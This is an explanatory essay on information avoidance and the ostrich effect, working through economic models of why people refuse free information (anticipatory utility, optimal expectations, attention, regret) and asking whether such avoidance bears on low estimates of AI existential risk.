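# Information avoidance and the ostrich effect, and what they imply for low estimates of AI risk

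## What information avoidance is and why it puzzles economists

Information avoidance is choosing not to learn something that one knows is available and would refuse to learn even if it were free. A woman whose father had an inherited disease may decline the blood test that would tell her whether she carries the gene. An investor may not check an account while the market is falling, and a lecturer may never read students' ratings. Economists and psychologists have studied such refusals in laboratories, clinics and brokerage records. The ostrich effect is a narrower form of avoidance in which people seek less information after a hint of bad news than after a hint of good news.

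Avoiding information can do harm. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a survey of research across economics and psychology, gives the example of HIV, where people who skip the test go without life-prolonging drugs and may infect others. But the survey also counts the pleasure of not knowing as a real benefit, so avoidance isn't necessarily foolish. A dieter who has already decided on dessert may enjoy it more without the calorie count.

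### What counts as avoidance

People have avoided very little of the information they lack, so Golman and colleagues set two conditions for what they call active avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if access were free.

The awareness condition excludes people who do not know the information exists. A man who has never heard of the genetic test for his family's disease is not avoiding its result. He would meet the condition if he knew the test was available, even without knowing what the result would be, just as the lecturer knows that the ratings exist without knowing how bad they are.

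The cost condition excludes people who skip information to save effort. Economists use the term "rational inattention" for leaving some facts unexamined because limited attention is better spent elsewhere. Someone who skips the small print of a phone contract, for example, is probably saving time. Golman and colleagues exclude such cases because reading would have taken effort. The distinction is clear in theory but hard to apply, since almost all information takes some money or effort to get. A patient who forgoes an expensive test may be put off by the price, the possible result or both. Patients may even blame the price, to themselves as much as to others, when it is not the reason. The most telling evidence therefore comes from people who turn down information that would take no money or effort to get, or who pay to stay ignorant.

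People can avoid information even when they already know its content. Someone who knows their bank account is empty may still not check the balance, and an academic may not read the reviewers' comments after a journal rejects their paper. They do this to avoid having to dwell on the news.

### The tactics

Golman and colleagues use "information avoidance" broadly, for anything people do or think to escape the conclusion an unbiased look at the information would lead to. The simplest way is not to look. In an experiment by Eil and Rao, people took an IQ test or had others rate their attractiveness, then received a private hint of how they had done. Those whose hint was worse than they had expected were less likely to choose to see the full result, and some paid to avoid it.

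Other people get the information but don't attend to it. In the 1960s, Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches obscured by static, which listeners could briefly clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed the button more often during a speech that denied the link between smoking and cancer than during one that affirmed it. Nonsmokers did the reverse.

People may also read evidence attentively but with a bias. Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the file of a lawsuit, paid them to predict accurately how the judge would rule, and then had them try to settle. Some negotiators learned which side they were on before reading the file, others only afterwards. Those who knew their side beforehand made far more biased predictions and more often ended in a costly deadlock. Since everyone had the same file and the same reward for accuracy, the bias must have arisen while they were reading.

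The evidence for forgetting is weaker. Ehrlich and colleagues asked car owners in the 1950s which advertisements they remembered reading. People who had just bought a new car recalled more advertisements for their own model than for others, while owners of older cars did not. The new owners may have forgotten advertisements that could make them regret their purchase, but they may also simply have read more advertisements for their own model. And when the researchers offered participants a choice of advertisements to comment on, they did not avoid the makes they had considered and rejected, contrary to what a theory of avoidance would suggest.

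Golman and colleagues also describe self-handicapping, which fits none of these headings. People impair their own performance so that the result will reveal nothing about their ability. Berglas and Jones gave some participants insoluble questions and told them that they had done well. Before a second test, participants then chose between a drug to improve their performance and one to impair it. Those who had faced the insoluble questions, and so had reason to think their success was a fluke, were more likely to choose the impairing drug.

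Someone who has declined to look knows that they are missing information, but a negotiator who has read the whole file with a bias has no warning that their understanding of it is skewed.

### Why free information should not hurt

In standard economics, information has only instrumental value, which comes from helping people make better decisions. People can ignore information that doesn't help and be no worse off, so the value of information can be zero but never negative.

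For example, a person might have a 20% chance of being ill. The value of being healthy is 100, of being ill and untreated 0, and of being ill but diagnosed early 16. Doctors will treat only after a positive test, and the test is free and accurate.

| | Healthy (80%) | Ill (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Test | 100 | 16 | 83.2 |

Without the test, the person can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. With it, they can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 16 = 83.2. The test is free and raises the average by 3.2, so the person should take it. The test would not lower the average however bad the treatment was. If the treatment did not work at all, the 16 would become a 0 and both rows would average 80. If the treatment were worse than the illness, the patient could decline it, and the average would again be 80.

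The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note of 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces its ancestry through Savage's textbook of 1954 and Hosiasson's paper of 1931 to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The idea is short. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each possible result. Someone who does not look must choose a single act to cover all the results. But the person who looks could always choose that same single act whatever the result turned out to be, and so cannot do worse on average. Write f(j,k) for the contribution that act j makes to the average when the result is k, already weighted by how probable that result is. Then

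Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side is the value of looking before acting, and the right side is the value of acting without looking. They are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, so looking could not have changed the decision.

The proof depends on conditions that Ahmed and Salow spell out in *Don't Look Now*. The information must be free in every sense, with no loss of money, time or other opportunities. Looking must not alter the events on which the choice depends. The person must also expect to revise their beliefs as the rules of probability require. Even then, the result holds only on average, so a racing tip that is worth hearing may still pick the wrong horse.

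Even with these qualifications, the theorem has critics, including Ahmed and Salow. They imagine an unmarked clock face whose hand can stand at any of 60 positions, and a viewer who can judge its position at a glance only to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the viewer now thinks "even" twice as likely as "odd" and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even. The bet loses. At every other position, too, the glance makes the wrong answer seem twice as likely as the right one, so a person who knew all this beforehand would do better not to look. The example assumes that the viewer cannot tell exactly what they have learned from the glance, and philosophers dispute whether perception works like that. In any case, it is hard to see how the same problem would arise with a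 laboratory report that reads either "positive" or "negative".

An older and more ordinary exception is that ignorance can help when other people respond to it. A union leader who has not polled the members on management's first offer can bargain harder, because management cannot be sure how little the members would accept. The standard result therefore covers only a person deciding alone.

Avoidance is a puzzle because a person who turns down the test in the example gives up 3.2 and gets nothing in return that appears in the table. The table may leave out something that matters, such as the dread of a bad result, which economists have since built into formal models. The test itself may have a drawback that an observer has missed, or the person may be making a mistake. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which of these explanations is true.

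### Where the ostrich comes from

The term "ostrich effect" began with a puzzle about interest rates. Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, found that Israeli government treasury bills had paid more than bank deposits of equal risk. Treasury bills would be expected to pay less, because their owners can sell them at any time, while a deposit ties the money up, and investors ordinarily accept a lower return for the freedom to sell. Taxes, risk and transaction costs did not explain the difference. Galai and Sade suggested that the freedom to sell exposes investors to steady market news, and that some will give up a little interest to avoid it. The gap was wider in periods of greater uncertainty, which is consistent with this explanation, but Galai and Sade inferred the avoidance from prices and did not observe any investor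 avoiding news.

Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, credit the term to Galai and Sade, who defined it as "avoiding apparently risky financial situations by pretending they do not exist." They widened it to cover avoiding any information that one fears will cause psychological discomfort. Their examples range from a patient with a worrying symptom to an executive who sees warning signs in a deal and does not investigate. They also made the idea testable by predicting that people who receive preliminary news will be more eager to find out the rest when that news is good. They tested this prediction on how often investors log in to their accounts. The ostrich effect is a difference in behavior between good and bad markets, so someone who hardly ever checks an account in either does not show it.

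Ostriches do not bury their heads in the sand. National Geographic attributes the saying to one of the bird's defensive behaviours. Karlsson and colleagues quote the Canadian Museum of Nature as saying that a hen threatened on her nest presses her neck flat along the ground to blend in.

### Beliefs as probabilities, and the case of AI

Probabilities give us a way to describe what avoidance does to a person's beliefs. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Torsell quotes an example from Hosiasson in which someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. Twelve of the 52 cards are court cards (jacks, queens or kings), so your prior that this is one of them is 12/52, or about 23%. You then notice a mark on the back, and you know that only one in five marked cards is a court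 card, so your posterior is 20%. The posterior is the share of the cases fitting the evidence in which the claim is true. If the pack has ten marked cards, for example, two of them are court cards, and two divided by ten is 20%. Bayesian updating means changing a probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants under the rules of probability.

An AI risk estimate is a belief of this kind. It is the probability a person states that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, and people in the field often call it "p(doom)". A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran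 from 0% to 70%, so no obvious line separates a low estimate from a normal one.

Estimates of different events are also easy to confuse. The expert panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Most people could survive such a catastrophe, so these figures are not AI risk estimates in the sense above.

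An AI risk estimate also can't be scored the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster who says "20% chance of rain" on a hundred days can count how many were wet. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to compare the estimate with the outcome. If humanity outlives the person who made it, the question is still open, and survival so far is compatible with an estimate of 5% as well as one of 0.1%. Permanent disempowerment might leave people alive to check, but they could need generations to be sure it was permanent.

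A forecaster's good record on other questions is only limited evidence that their estimates of very rare events are reliable. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* imagines two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1%. On a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a partial solution to the long wait for outcomes. They would score teams of proven forecasters on how well they predict each other's median forecast, which gives them feedback within days. They regard this as a "silver standard" for use when the outcome itself is unavailable. The essay objects that this method still provides no comparable past events to reason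 from and does not correct exaggerated estimates of very rare events.

People who avoid finding out about an illness eventually develop symptoms, and investors who ignore a falling market discover their losses when they need the money. Someone with a mistaken AI risk estimate may never be corrected in this way, and has only arguments and indirect evidence to go on, which are easy to avoid. This raises the questions of why people refuse free and useful information, and whether people give low AI risk estimates because they have refused to engage with evidence that would have raised them.

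## The view that people avoid information to protect how they feel

The person in the illness example who turns down the free test gives up 3.2 points on average. But that figure covers only the final outcome and leaves out how the person feels while waiting for it, which may take many years. Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or distress people feel now because of what they expect later. If these feelings matter enough, a free and useful test can leave someone worse off, and refusing it is then reasonable. Economists have built several models of this idea, which differ in who they predict will refuse and when.

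### Hope and dread while waiting

In 1978, Kreps and Porteus showed how to describe someone who cares about when uncertainty ends as well as how it ends. Caplin and Leahy's *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001) extended the standard theory of choice to people who feel hope or anxiety before they know the outcome. Kőszegi applied the idea to patients in 2003.

In the illness example, suppose that how good the person feels while waiting equals the square root of the payoff they expect. They expect 80 without the test, and taking it would tell them whether to expect 100 or 16.

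No test: √80 = 8.94

Test: 0.8 × √100 + 0.2 × √16 = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

Someone who chooses by how the wait will feel therefore refuses the test, even though it is free and would improve their health. The square root produces this result because each extra point of hope adds less comfort than the one before. Good news adds little for a person who already expects to be fine, raising the feeling from 8.94 to 10, a gain of 1.06. Bad news lowers it to 4, a loss of 4.94. The possible loss slightly outweighs the possible gain, even though good news is four times as likely.

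A better treatment can change the decision. If early treatment were worth 25 instead of 16, testing would give 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.0, and the person would take the test. They would switch to testing once treatment was worth about 22. If treatment did nothing, testing would give only 8, so the person has the most reason to refuse the test when they can do the least about the illness.

The example leaves out the value of the better health itself. If the person counted that too, the test would improve their health by 3.2 points and reduce their comfort by 0.14 points, and they would refuse it only if they weighted comfort more than 22 times as heavily as health. These units are arbitrary, but anticipation has to be strong or long-lasting to outweigh a real medical benefit. It can be both, and someone who learns at 20 that they will fall ill at 40 has two decades to think about it.

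Caplin and Leahy also found that anticipation can make people's plans inconsistent over time. For example, planning to take a test next year may make a person feel better now. When the appointment comes, they have already had that comfort, so it gives them no reason to go. *Anticipatory Utility*, a summary of Caplin's work, describes a later model of AIDS testing that includes people's fear of the test and is used to look for a scheme that would encourage them to take it anyway.

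However, the square-root model does not produce the ostrich effect. Suppose no treatment exists, so the result has no practical use. At a 20% risk of illness, not knowing gives 8.94 and knowing gives 8. At an 80% risk, not knowing gives √20 = 4.47 and knowing gives 0.2 × 10 = 2. The person refuses the result in both cases, and would do so at any risk between 0% and 100%. Eliaz and Spiegler raised this problem in 2006. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) write in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* that many such models wrongly imply that a person who avoids information when expecting the worst must also avoid it when expecting the best.

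When treatment is available, the example contradicts the ostrich effect. With treatment worth 16, the person refuses the test at any risk below about 56% and takes it at any higher risk. At an 80% risk, testing gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 4.47 for not knowing. Someone who is probably ill has less comfort to lose by testing and is more likely to need the treatment.

### Suspecting bad news and knowing it

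Karlsson and colleagues built their model to explain why people would check their investments after good news but not after bad. In the model, an investor hears that the market has risen or fallen. They expect their own shares to have matched the market on average, though the shares may have done better or worse. They can log in now to see exactly how they did, or wait and find out later anyway. Their feelings depend on the gap between how well they think they have done and a reference point, the level they are used to.

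Looking changes those feelings in two ways. Knowing something for certain has more emotional force than suspecting it, so looking multiplies today's feeling by 1 + α. Karlsson and colleagues call α the impact effect. Looking also lets the investor get used to the new level at once, which leaves nothing more to feel later. An investor who doesn't look adjusts only part of the way, and feels the remaining fraction θ of the news when they finally find out.

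Let p be the preliminary news from the radio, and suppose for simplicity that a gain feels exactly as good as an equal loss feels bad. The reference point starts at zero. The investor's average feelings over the two dates are then:

Look now: (1 + α)p today and nothing later, which comes to (1 + α)p

Wait: p today and θp later, which comes to (1 + θ)p

Gain from looking: (1 + α)p − (1 + θ)p = (α − θ)p

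With α = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, a market move of 10 points in either direction gives these results:

| | Market up (p = +10) | Market down (p = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Look now | 15 | −15 |
| Wait | 12 | −12 |
| Gain from looking | 3 | −3 |

In the ostrich effect, investors check their portfolios when the market is up and wait when it is down. Looking makes good news feel better and bad news feel worse, which is called the impact effect. In this case, the impact effect is stronger than the effect of delaying adjustment to the news.

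The pattern reverses if θ is larger than α. With θ = 0.7, waiting gives 17 in the rising market and −17 in the falling one, while looking still gives 15 and −15. The investor would now check in a falling market to get the pain over with, and hold off in a rising one to have something to look forward to. Karlsson and colleagues call this an "anti-ostrich" effect, and the theory allows it. They infer from investors' logins that α must be large and θ small, so the same logins can't also be independent evidence for those values.

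Looking may also help an investor spot a trade worth making. If that possibility were worth 4 points in the example, it would outweigh the 3 points of distress, and the investor would log in even in a falling market. Karlsson and colleagues therefore expect some investors, but not all, to stop looking when the market is down.

Karlsson and colleagues also consider investors who dislike risk, for whom a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. When the market is flat, such an investor's own shares are as likely to disappoint as to please, and looking would intensify the feeling either way, so the investor does better to wait. They therefore predict that these investors will avoid looking after neutral news as well as bad news, but will still check more often in flat markets than in sharply falling ones. Their data only partly supported the predicted difference between flat and sharply falling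 markets.

In this model nobody deceives themselves. The investor in the falling market believes that they have probably lost 10 points, which is right on average, and avoids looking only to keep the loss from becoming vivid. Whether that is wise depends on how well they can predict their own feelings. Waiting a long time can also backfire, because an investor who never faces a loss keeps comparing their wealth with an outdated, higher figure and is repeatedly disappointed. Karlsson and colleagues compare this to "death by a thousand cuts" and expect impatient people to be the most prone to it.

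The model could also describe parents who notice worrying signs in a child and must decide whether to seek an autism diagnosis now or wait until the condition is obvious.

### When being wrong costs little

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, allow beliefs themselves to be wrong. They suppose that people hold whatever beliefs give them the best life on average, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and how things turn out. Optimism makes the future more pleasant to think about but leads to worse decisions, and optimal expectations are the beliefs that best balance the two. Brunnermeier and Parker treat this process as unconscious and assume that people cannot tell that their beliefs are biased.

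In this model, a little optimism is nearly always worth having. If an investor has the right balance between a bank deposit and shares, moving slightly more into shares barely changes how well off they can expect to be, because the extra return and the extra risk almost cancel out. Slightly overrating the shares therefore does almost no harm, while any optimism adds to the pleasure of looking forward.

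A simplified version shows how much optimism is best. Suppose that overestimating the chance of a good outcome by b gives someone b units of pleasure, and that the resulting mistakes do c × b² units of harm. If c is 5, overestimating by one percentage point (b = 0.01) brings 0.01 units of pleasure and 0.0005 units of harm, a twentieth as much. Doubling the bias doubles the pleasure but quadruples the harm. At 20 percentage points, both are 0.2 and there is no net benefit. Pleasure minus harm is greatest at 10 points, or in general at b = 1/(2c).

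| Cost of mistakes (c) | Best overestimate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 percentage point |
| 5 | 10 percentage points |
| 1 | 50 percentage points |

Beliefs should therefore be most distorted when being wrong harms the believer least. Brunnermeier and Parker support this with experiments in which people gave optimistic probabilities, particularly when nothing depended on their answers. Weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds, who have more to lose from a mistake, make very accurate predictions. They also cite research suggesting that practice alone does not produce this accuracy.

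Lottery tickets are an extreme case. A ticket costs little, and it lets the buyer imagine being rich. Brunnermeier and Parker show that someone with optimal expectations may buy an asset that loses money on average if it offers a small chance of a very large gain. In their model, a person can be convinced that their number will come up, but can't believe that they will win a lottery they haven't entered.

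The relevant harm from a mistaken belief is the harm to the person who holds it. A voter who misjudges the danger of an epidemic may support a disastrous policy, but a single vote changes so little that the mistake barely affects the voter. Most people's AI risk estimates are like this. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% when the evidence warrants 10% will probably do the same job, save the same amount and face the same danger as if they had been right. Distortion is more likely when errors do the believer so little harm, but that doesn't show that any particular low estimate is distorted. Brunnermeier and Parker themselves accept that people may be unable to hold beliefs far from reality even when mistakes do them no harm.

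Holding an optimistic belief is different from refusing information, but Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) connected the two in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disorder. They added a test to the model and assumed that people who have seen their result can no longer believe what they like, so taking the test means giving up the ability to stay hopeful regardless of the result.

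Suppose being healthy and living accordingly is worth 1, being ill and prepared is worth 0, and being ill and unprepared is worse, at −Ω. The chance of illness is p, and looking forward to an outcome counts δ times as much as the outcome itself. An untested person can believe they are healthy and enjoy the full δ, but they then live as a healthy person would, even if they are ill. A tested person always prepares correctly, but can look forward to good health only if the result is good.

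No test: δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

Test: δ(1 − p) + (1 − p)

Gain from testing: p(Ω − δ)

If the person is healthy, the test changes nothing, because they already believed they were healthy and acted accordingly. If they are ill, the test lets them prepare, which is worth Ω to them, but takes away hope worth δ. Someone who values the hope more than the preparation refuses even a free test, whatever their risk.

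Anyone else would take a free test, but a little trouble or expense might put them off. With Ω = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the test is worth 0.04 to a person with a 20% risk and 0.1 to a person with a 50% risk. If the test required time and money worth 0.05, only the second person would take it. The first person is not avoiding information in the strict sense, since they would accept it if it were free. In this example, the value of the test rises with risk up to about 72%. Above that, people would live as though they were ill even without being tested, so the test adds less.

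Oster and colleagues conclude that people who refuse testing in this way are not making a mistake by their own standards, and that forcing them to get tested would leave them worse off. They make an exception for diseases such as HIV, where testing also benefits other people.

### Beliefs matter when people think about them

A person can know that they will die one day and feel nothing about it for weeks at a time. Golman and Loewenstein developed a theory in 2018 in which a belief affects how people feel only to the extent that they are paying attention to it. The appendix to *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* gives the formula. Each question that is on a person's mind contributes

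w × (Σ π(A)v(A) − H)

Here w is the attention the person gives to the question, π(A) is the probability they give to an answer A, and v(A) is how pleasant or unpleasant that answer is to think about. H measures their uncertainty, which is zero when they are sure of the answer and greatest when every answer seems equally likely. In this theory people dislike uncertainty, so finding out has some appeal whatever the answer. But finding out also surprises them, which makes them pay more attention to the answer for a while.

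An employee who has not opened her performance review might think it equally likely that she missed one target, which would be worth −2, or several, which would be worth −4. The average is −3, and her uncertainty between the two equally likely answers counts as 1. In this example, her attention to the question is 1 now, and the surprise of reading the review would raise it to 1.5.

Leave it closed: 1 × (−3 − 1) = −4

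Read it: 1.5 × (−3 − 0) = −4.5

She leaves the review closed because reading it would add 1 by satisfying her curiosity but take away 1.5 by making her dwell on bad news. If the two possible answers were good, worth +2 and +4, she would read it, since reading would give her 4.5 and leaving it closed would give her 2. Eliaz and Spiegler's objection doesn't apply to this theory, because the theory relies on a change in her attention, and she knows in advance whether she likes thinking about the subject.

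Now suppose that her manager has scheduled a meeting about the review and she can't put it out of her mind. Her attention is already 2, and reading would raise it to 2.5. Leaving the review closed gives 2 × −4 = −8, and reading it gives 2.5 × −3 = −7.5, so this time she reads it, though she expects the same bad news as before. Golman and colleagues suggest that patients may behave this way, avoiding a test so they don't have to think about illness but perhaps wanting a diagnosis once they have symptoms they can't ignore.

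Golman and colleagues tested part of the theory on 498 online workers, who had to identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Half the workers got an easy version and half got a hard one. Each worker then saw two possible scores, usually 20 points apart, and could do an unpaid task of about three minutes to find out which was theirs. In the easy group, 63% started the task, compared with 50% in the hard group. Among workers whose two possible scores were both above average, 66% started it, compared with 46% of those whose scores were both below average.

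The score had no practical use, so the difference between the groups is hard to explain by a wish to make better decisions. The effort of the task may explain why many people declined, but not why the groups differed, because the task took the same effort in both. People were assigned the hard version of the test at random, so something about it made them less willing to learn their score. The most likely reason is that they expected bad news, although a frustrating test might also have made them less interested in the subject. Still, nearly half of those who could expect only bad news were willing to do the task to get their score.

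These results also count against a different kind of model, in which people avoid information to protect their opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole, and later Kőszegi, proposed that confident people avoid feedback because it could lower their opinion of themselves, while people with a low opinion of themselves welcome feedback because it could raise it. Golman and colleagues report that most studies find the opposite.

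Their evidence on attention is weaker. In another experiment, they emailed 398 people an offer to reveal their test score, either soon after the test or after a longer delay. In the early group 46% accepted, against 37% in the late group, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer for responses within an hour of the email, at 30% against 19%.

The theory also implies that avoidance can make people feel worse in the long run. The surprise of bad news wears off, and once people have adjusted to a definite answer, they think about it less than they did when they were unsure. A parent who suspects their child is taking drugs but avoids finding out may go on worrying for years. Golman and colleagues therefore expect people who plan further ahead to be more willing to face bad news, and they cite a finding that people with longer financial planning horizons are more likely to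 be screened for cancer. The pleasure of good news fades in the same way. When Wilson and colleagues gave people an unexpected dollar coin, the pleasure lasted longer if the card that came with it was hard to understand.

### Where the models disagree

All four models can explain why someone would refuse a free test, so a refusal alone does not favor any of them. They differ in which people they predict will refuse.

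| Model | Who should avoid most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory utility (square-root version) | People who expect to be fine and could do little about bad news | The same people refusing useless news after a bad hint but seeking it after a good one |
| Karlsson and colleagues | People who have just had a hint of bad news | People looking more after a bad hint when they can do nothing about it |
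| Optimal expectations with a test | People who value hope more than being prepared | People with accurate beliefs refusing a free test, or beliefs being just as rosy where mistakes are expensive |
| Golman and colleagues | People who expect a bad answer to a question they can otherwise forget | Reminders failing to make people more curious about good or neutral answers |

The experiment with the photographs goes against the square-root version, since workers were keener on a useless score when they expected it to be good. The experiment is also hard to explain with optimal expectations. If a result is of no use, Ω is zero and the gain from testing is −pδ, which is never positive, so people should at best be indifferent to getting the result. Yet two-thirds of those expecting good news worked to get it. To account for this, the optimal expectations model would have to include curiosity, as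 Golman and colleagues' model does.

If more people take a medical test when their risk of illness is high, both optimal expectations and the ostrich effect can accommodate it. Under optimal expectations, Oster and colleagues expect more people to test as their risk rises, at least up to a point. Karlsson and colleagues, who model the ostrich effect, expect people to look less as the news gets worse, but they allow usefulness to outweigh distress, and a test is more useful when the risk is higher. When a result is useless, both models imply that people have more reason to avoid it as the risk goes up.

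Golman and colleagues' model is also somewhat flexible. The employee with the meeting ahead of her reads the review only because the surprise adds the same 0.5 to her attention as before. If people who are already preoccupied react more strongly to surprises, reminders could make them avoid bad news even more. Golman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they make a firm prediction about reminders only when the possible answers are neutral or good.

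The models differ more clearly on what people who refuse information believe. In the square-root example, someone who turns down the test still thinks they have a 20% chance of being ill. Karlsson and colleagues' investor expects the correct loss on average, and Golman and colleagues assume that people follow the rules of probability. Only the optimal expectations model implies that people who refuse are too hopeful as well as uninformed. Researchers can check this by asking people who refused a test how likely they think bad news is and comparing their answers with the real odds.

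## The view that people usually have other reasons, some of them good

The models in the last section all assume a person who refuses information because of how it would feel. Other researchers think that people often refuse it because they are busy, find it useful not to know, would be obliged to act if they knew, or don't trust the source. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV and found that 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Golman and colleagues report that 23% of these people said they were afraid of the result. The other 77% did not give fear as a reason, although some of them may have felt it.

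### Attention is scarce

In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, people have limited attention and have to ration it, as they do money. In the illness example, the free test was worth 3.2 points on average. If the effort of booking the appointment and making sense of the result was as bad as losing 4 points, the person would do better to skip the test, even if they weren't afraid of what it might show.

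On this theory, people skip information that takes a lot of effort or is unlikely to change what they do. They would read more when the stakes rise, or when someone offers them a short summary. If two pieces of news were equally useful and equally quick to read, people would be just as likely to read the more unpleasant one. They would not give up money to avoid a result they could read in a moment.

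Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two incurable herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought more serious. Both results take equally long to read, so saving attention can't explain the difference. Dread probably explains it, perhaps along with shame. Still, 84% did not pay to avoid the second result. The experiment shows that some people actively want not to know, but it can't show how many of those who skip an ordinary test feel the same way.

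Golman and colleagues reply that people also choose what to attend to based on comfort. Someone with a full inbox has to leave some messages unread, and may leave the unpleasant ones. Being busy then explains why they skipped some messages, but not why they skipped the unpleasant ones.

### Ignorance can be useful

Deliberate ignorance is a conscious choice not to know something, whatever the motive and whether or not the choice is wise. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel surveyed such choices in 2016 and argued that they often serve a purpose. Regulating emotion, such as protecting one's mood, is one of several purposes they list.

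| What ignorance is for | Example | What would tell it apart from mood protection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating emotion and avoiding regret | A scientist has his genome read but asks not to hear about his risk of dementia | Nothing, since this includes mood protection |
| Keeping suspense or surprise | Parents don't ask the sex of their unborn child | They would be happy with either answer |
| Protecting performance | An anxious student doesn't look at a practice score before the exam | The student looks once the exam is over |
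| Gaining an advantage over others | A pedestrian stares at a phone so that other people have to step aside | The pedestrian looks up when nobody else will give way |
| Staying impartial | An employer hides the names on job applications | The employer hides flattering details as well as damaging ones |
| Managing too much information | A reader ignores most of the day's news | The reader accepts a short summary, even of bad news |

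In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017) mention James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, as someone who avoided bad news that he could do nothing to prevent. They also point out that American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury to avoid bias, and that scientists run double-blind experiments for a similar reason.

Employers and other evaluators sometimes choose this kind of ignorance by not learning irrelevant or biasing facts about the people they judge. Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025) review research on this practice in *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*. Curiosity and mistaken beliefs about how useful such facts are both affect whether people make this choice. An evaluator who gives in to curiosity may judge worse for knowing more. The standard result that knowing more does not worsen judgment applies only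 to people who give each fact its proper weight.

Golman and colleagues accept that ignorance can bring a strategic advantage, and they would count suspense as a feeling like any other. So the two sides disagree more about which motive explains a given refusal of information than about which motives exist.

### Regretting having asked

In Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's own theory, people imagine how much they might regret asking a question and how much they might regret not asking it, and they choose the option with the smaller possible regret. The theory covers questions that people care about, when the answer is free and will come out eventually, and when knowing it early has both advantages and drawbacks.

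Their main example is the date of one's own death. Compared with not knowing, a 50-year-old might value learning that she will die early at −50, that she will live about as long as most people at 0, and that she will live long at +20. The most she can regret is 50 if she asks and 20, for missing good news, if she doesn't, so she doesn't ask. For a 20-year-old, to whom death seems remote, the values might be −10, 0 and +10, and he would be indifferent between asking and not asking.

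The theory therefore predicts that people want to know less as an event comes closer. Golman and colleagues' theory of attention suggests the opposite for anyone who can't stop thinking about what is coming, since they have less peace of mind to lose. Asking the same people repeatedly as an event approached could help show which theory is right. Another test would be to change the odds. The regret rule doesn't depend on probabilities, so the 50-year-old's decision is the same whether her chance of an early death is 1% or 30%. In the models of anticipation, that chance affects how much she gains or loses by asking.

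The fear of regret is itself a feeling, so this account is only partly a rival to the one in the last section. Its main addition is that it also covers people who turn down good news. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had interviewers visit 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population, and ask whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions. These are the German results:

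| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| The result of a soccer match you have recorded and are watching | 76.9% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
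| Whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish figures were 1.5 percentage points lower on average. Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know the answer every time.

These percentages are much higher than the 10% to 30% of people who Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero say typically refuse medical tests. But they chose questions that seemed likely to put people off, and left out any where knowing would be purely an advantage, such as next week's lottery numbers. They conclude only that people prefer ignorance about these ten things. Most of the questions were also hypothetical, since nobody can tell a newly married couple, for example, whether they will divorce. The sapphire test would have cost €50 and the buyer could not return the stone, so people may have refused it just to save money.

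To test the role of regret, the interviewers also offered people a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with an even chance of winning €100 or nothing. Someone who takes the sure sum never finds out what the gamble would have paid, and so has nothing to regret. On all ten questions, people who accepted less than €50 to avoid the gamble were more likely to refuse information than people who preferred to gamble, by an average of 4 percentage points. A similar test with losses gave an average difference of 3.2 points.

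The pattern is consistent but weak, and regret isn't the only explanation for it. In the square-root model, people refuse a test because each extra point of hope adds less comfort than the one before. If each extra dollar also adds less satisfaction for them, they will prefer a sure sum to a gamble too.

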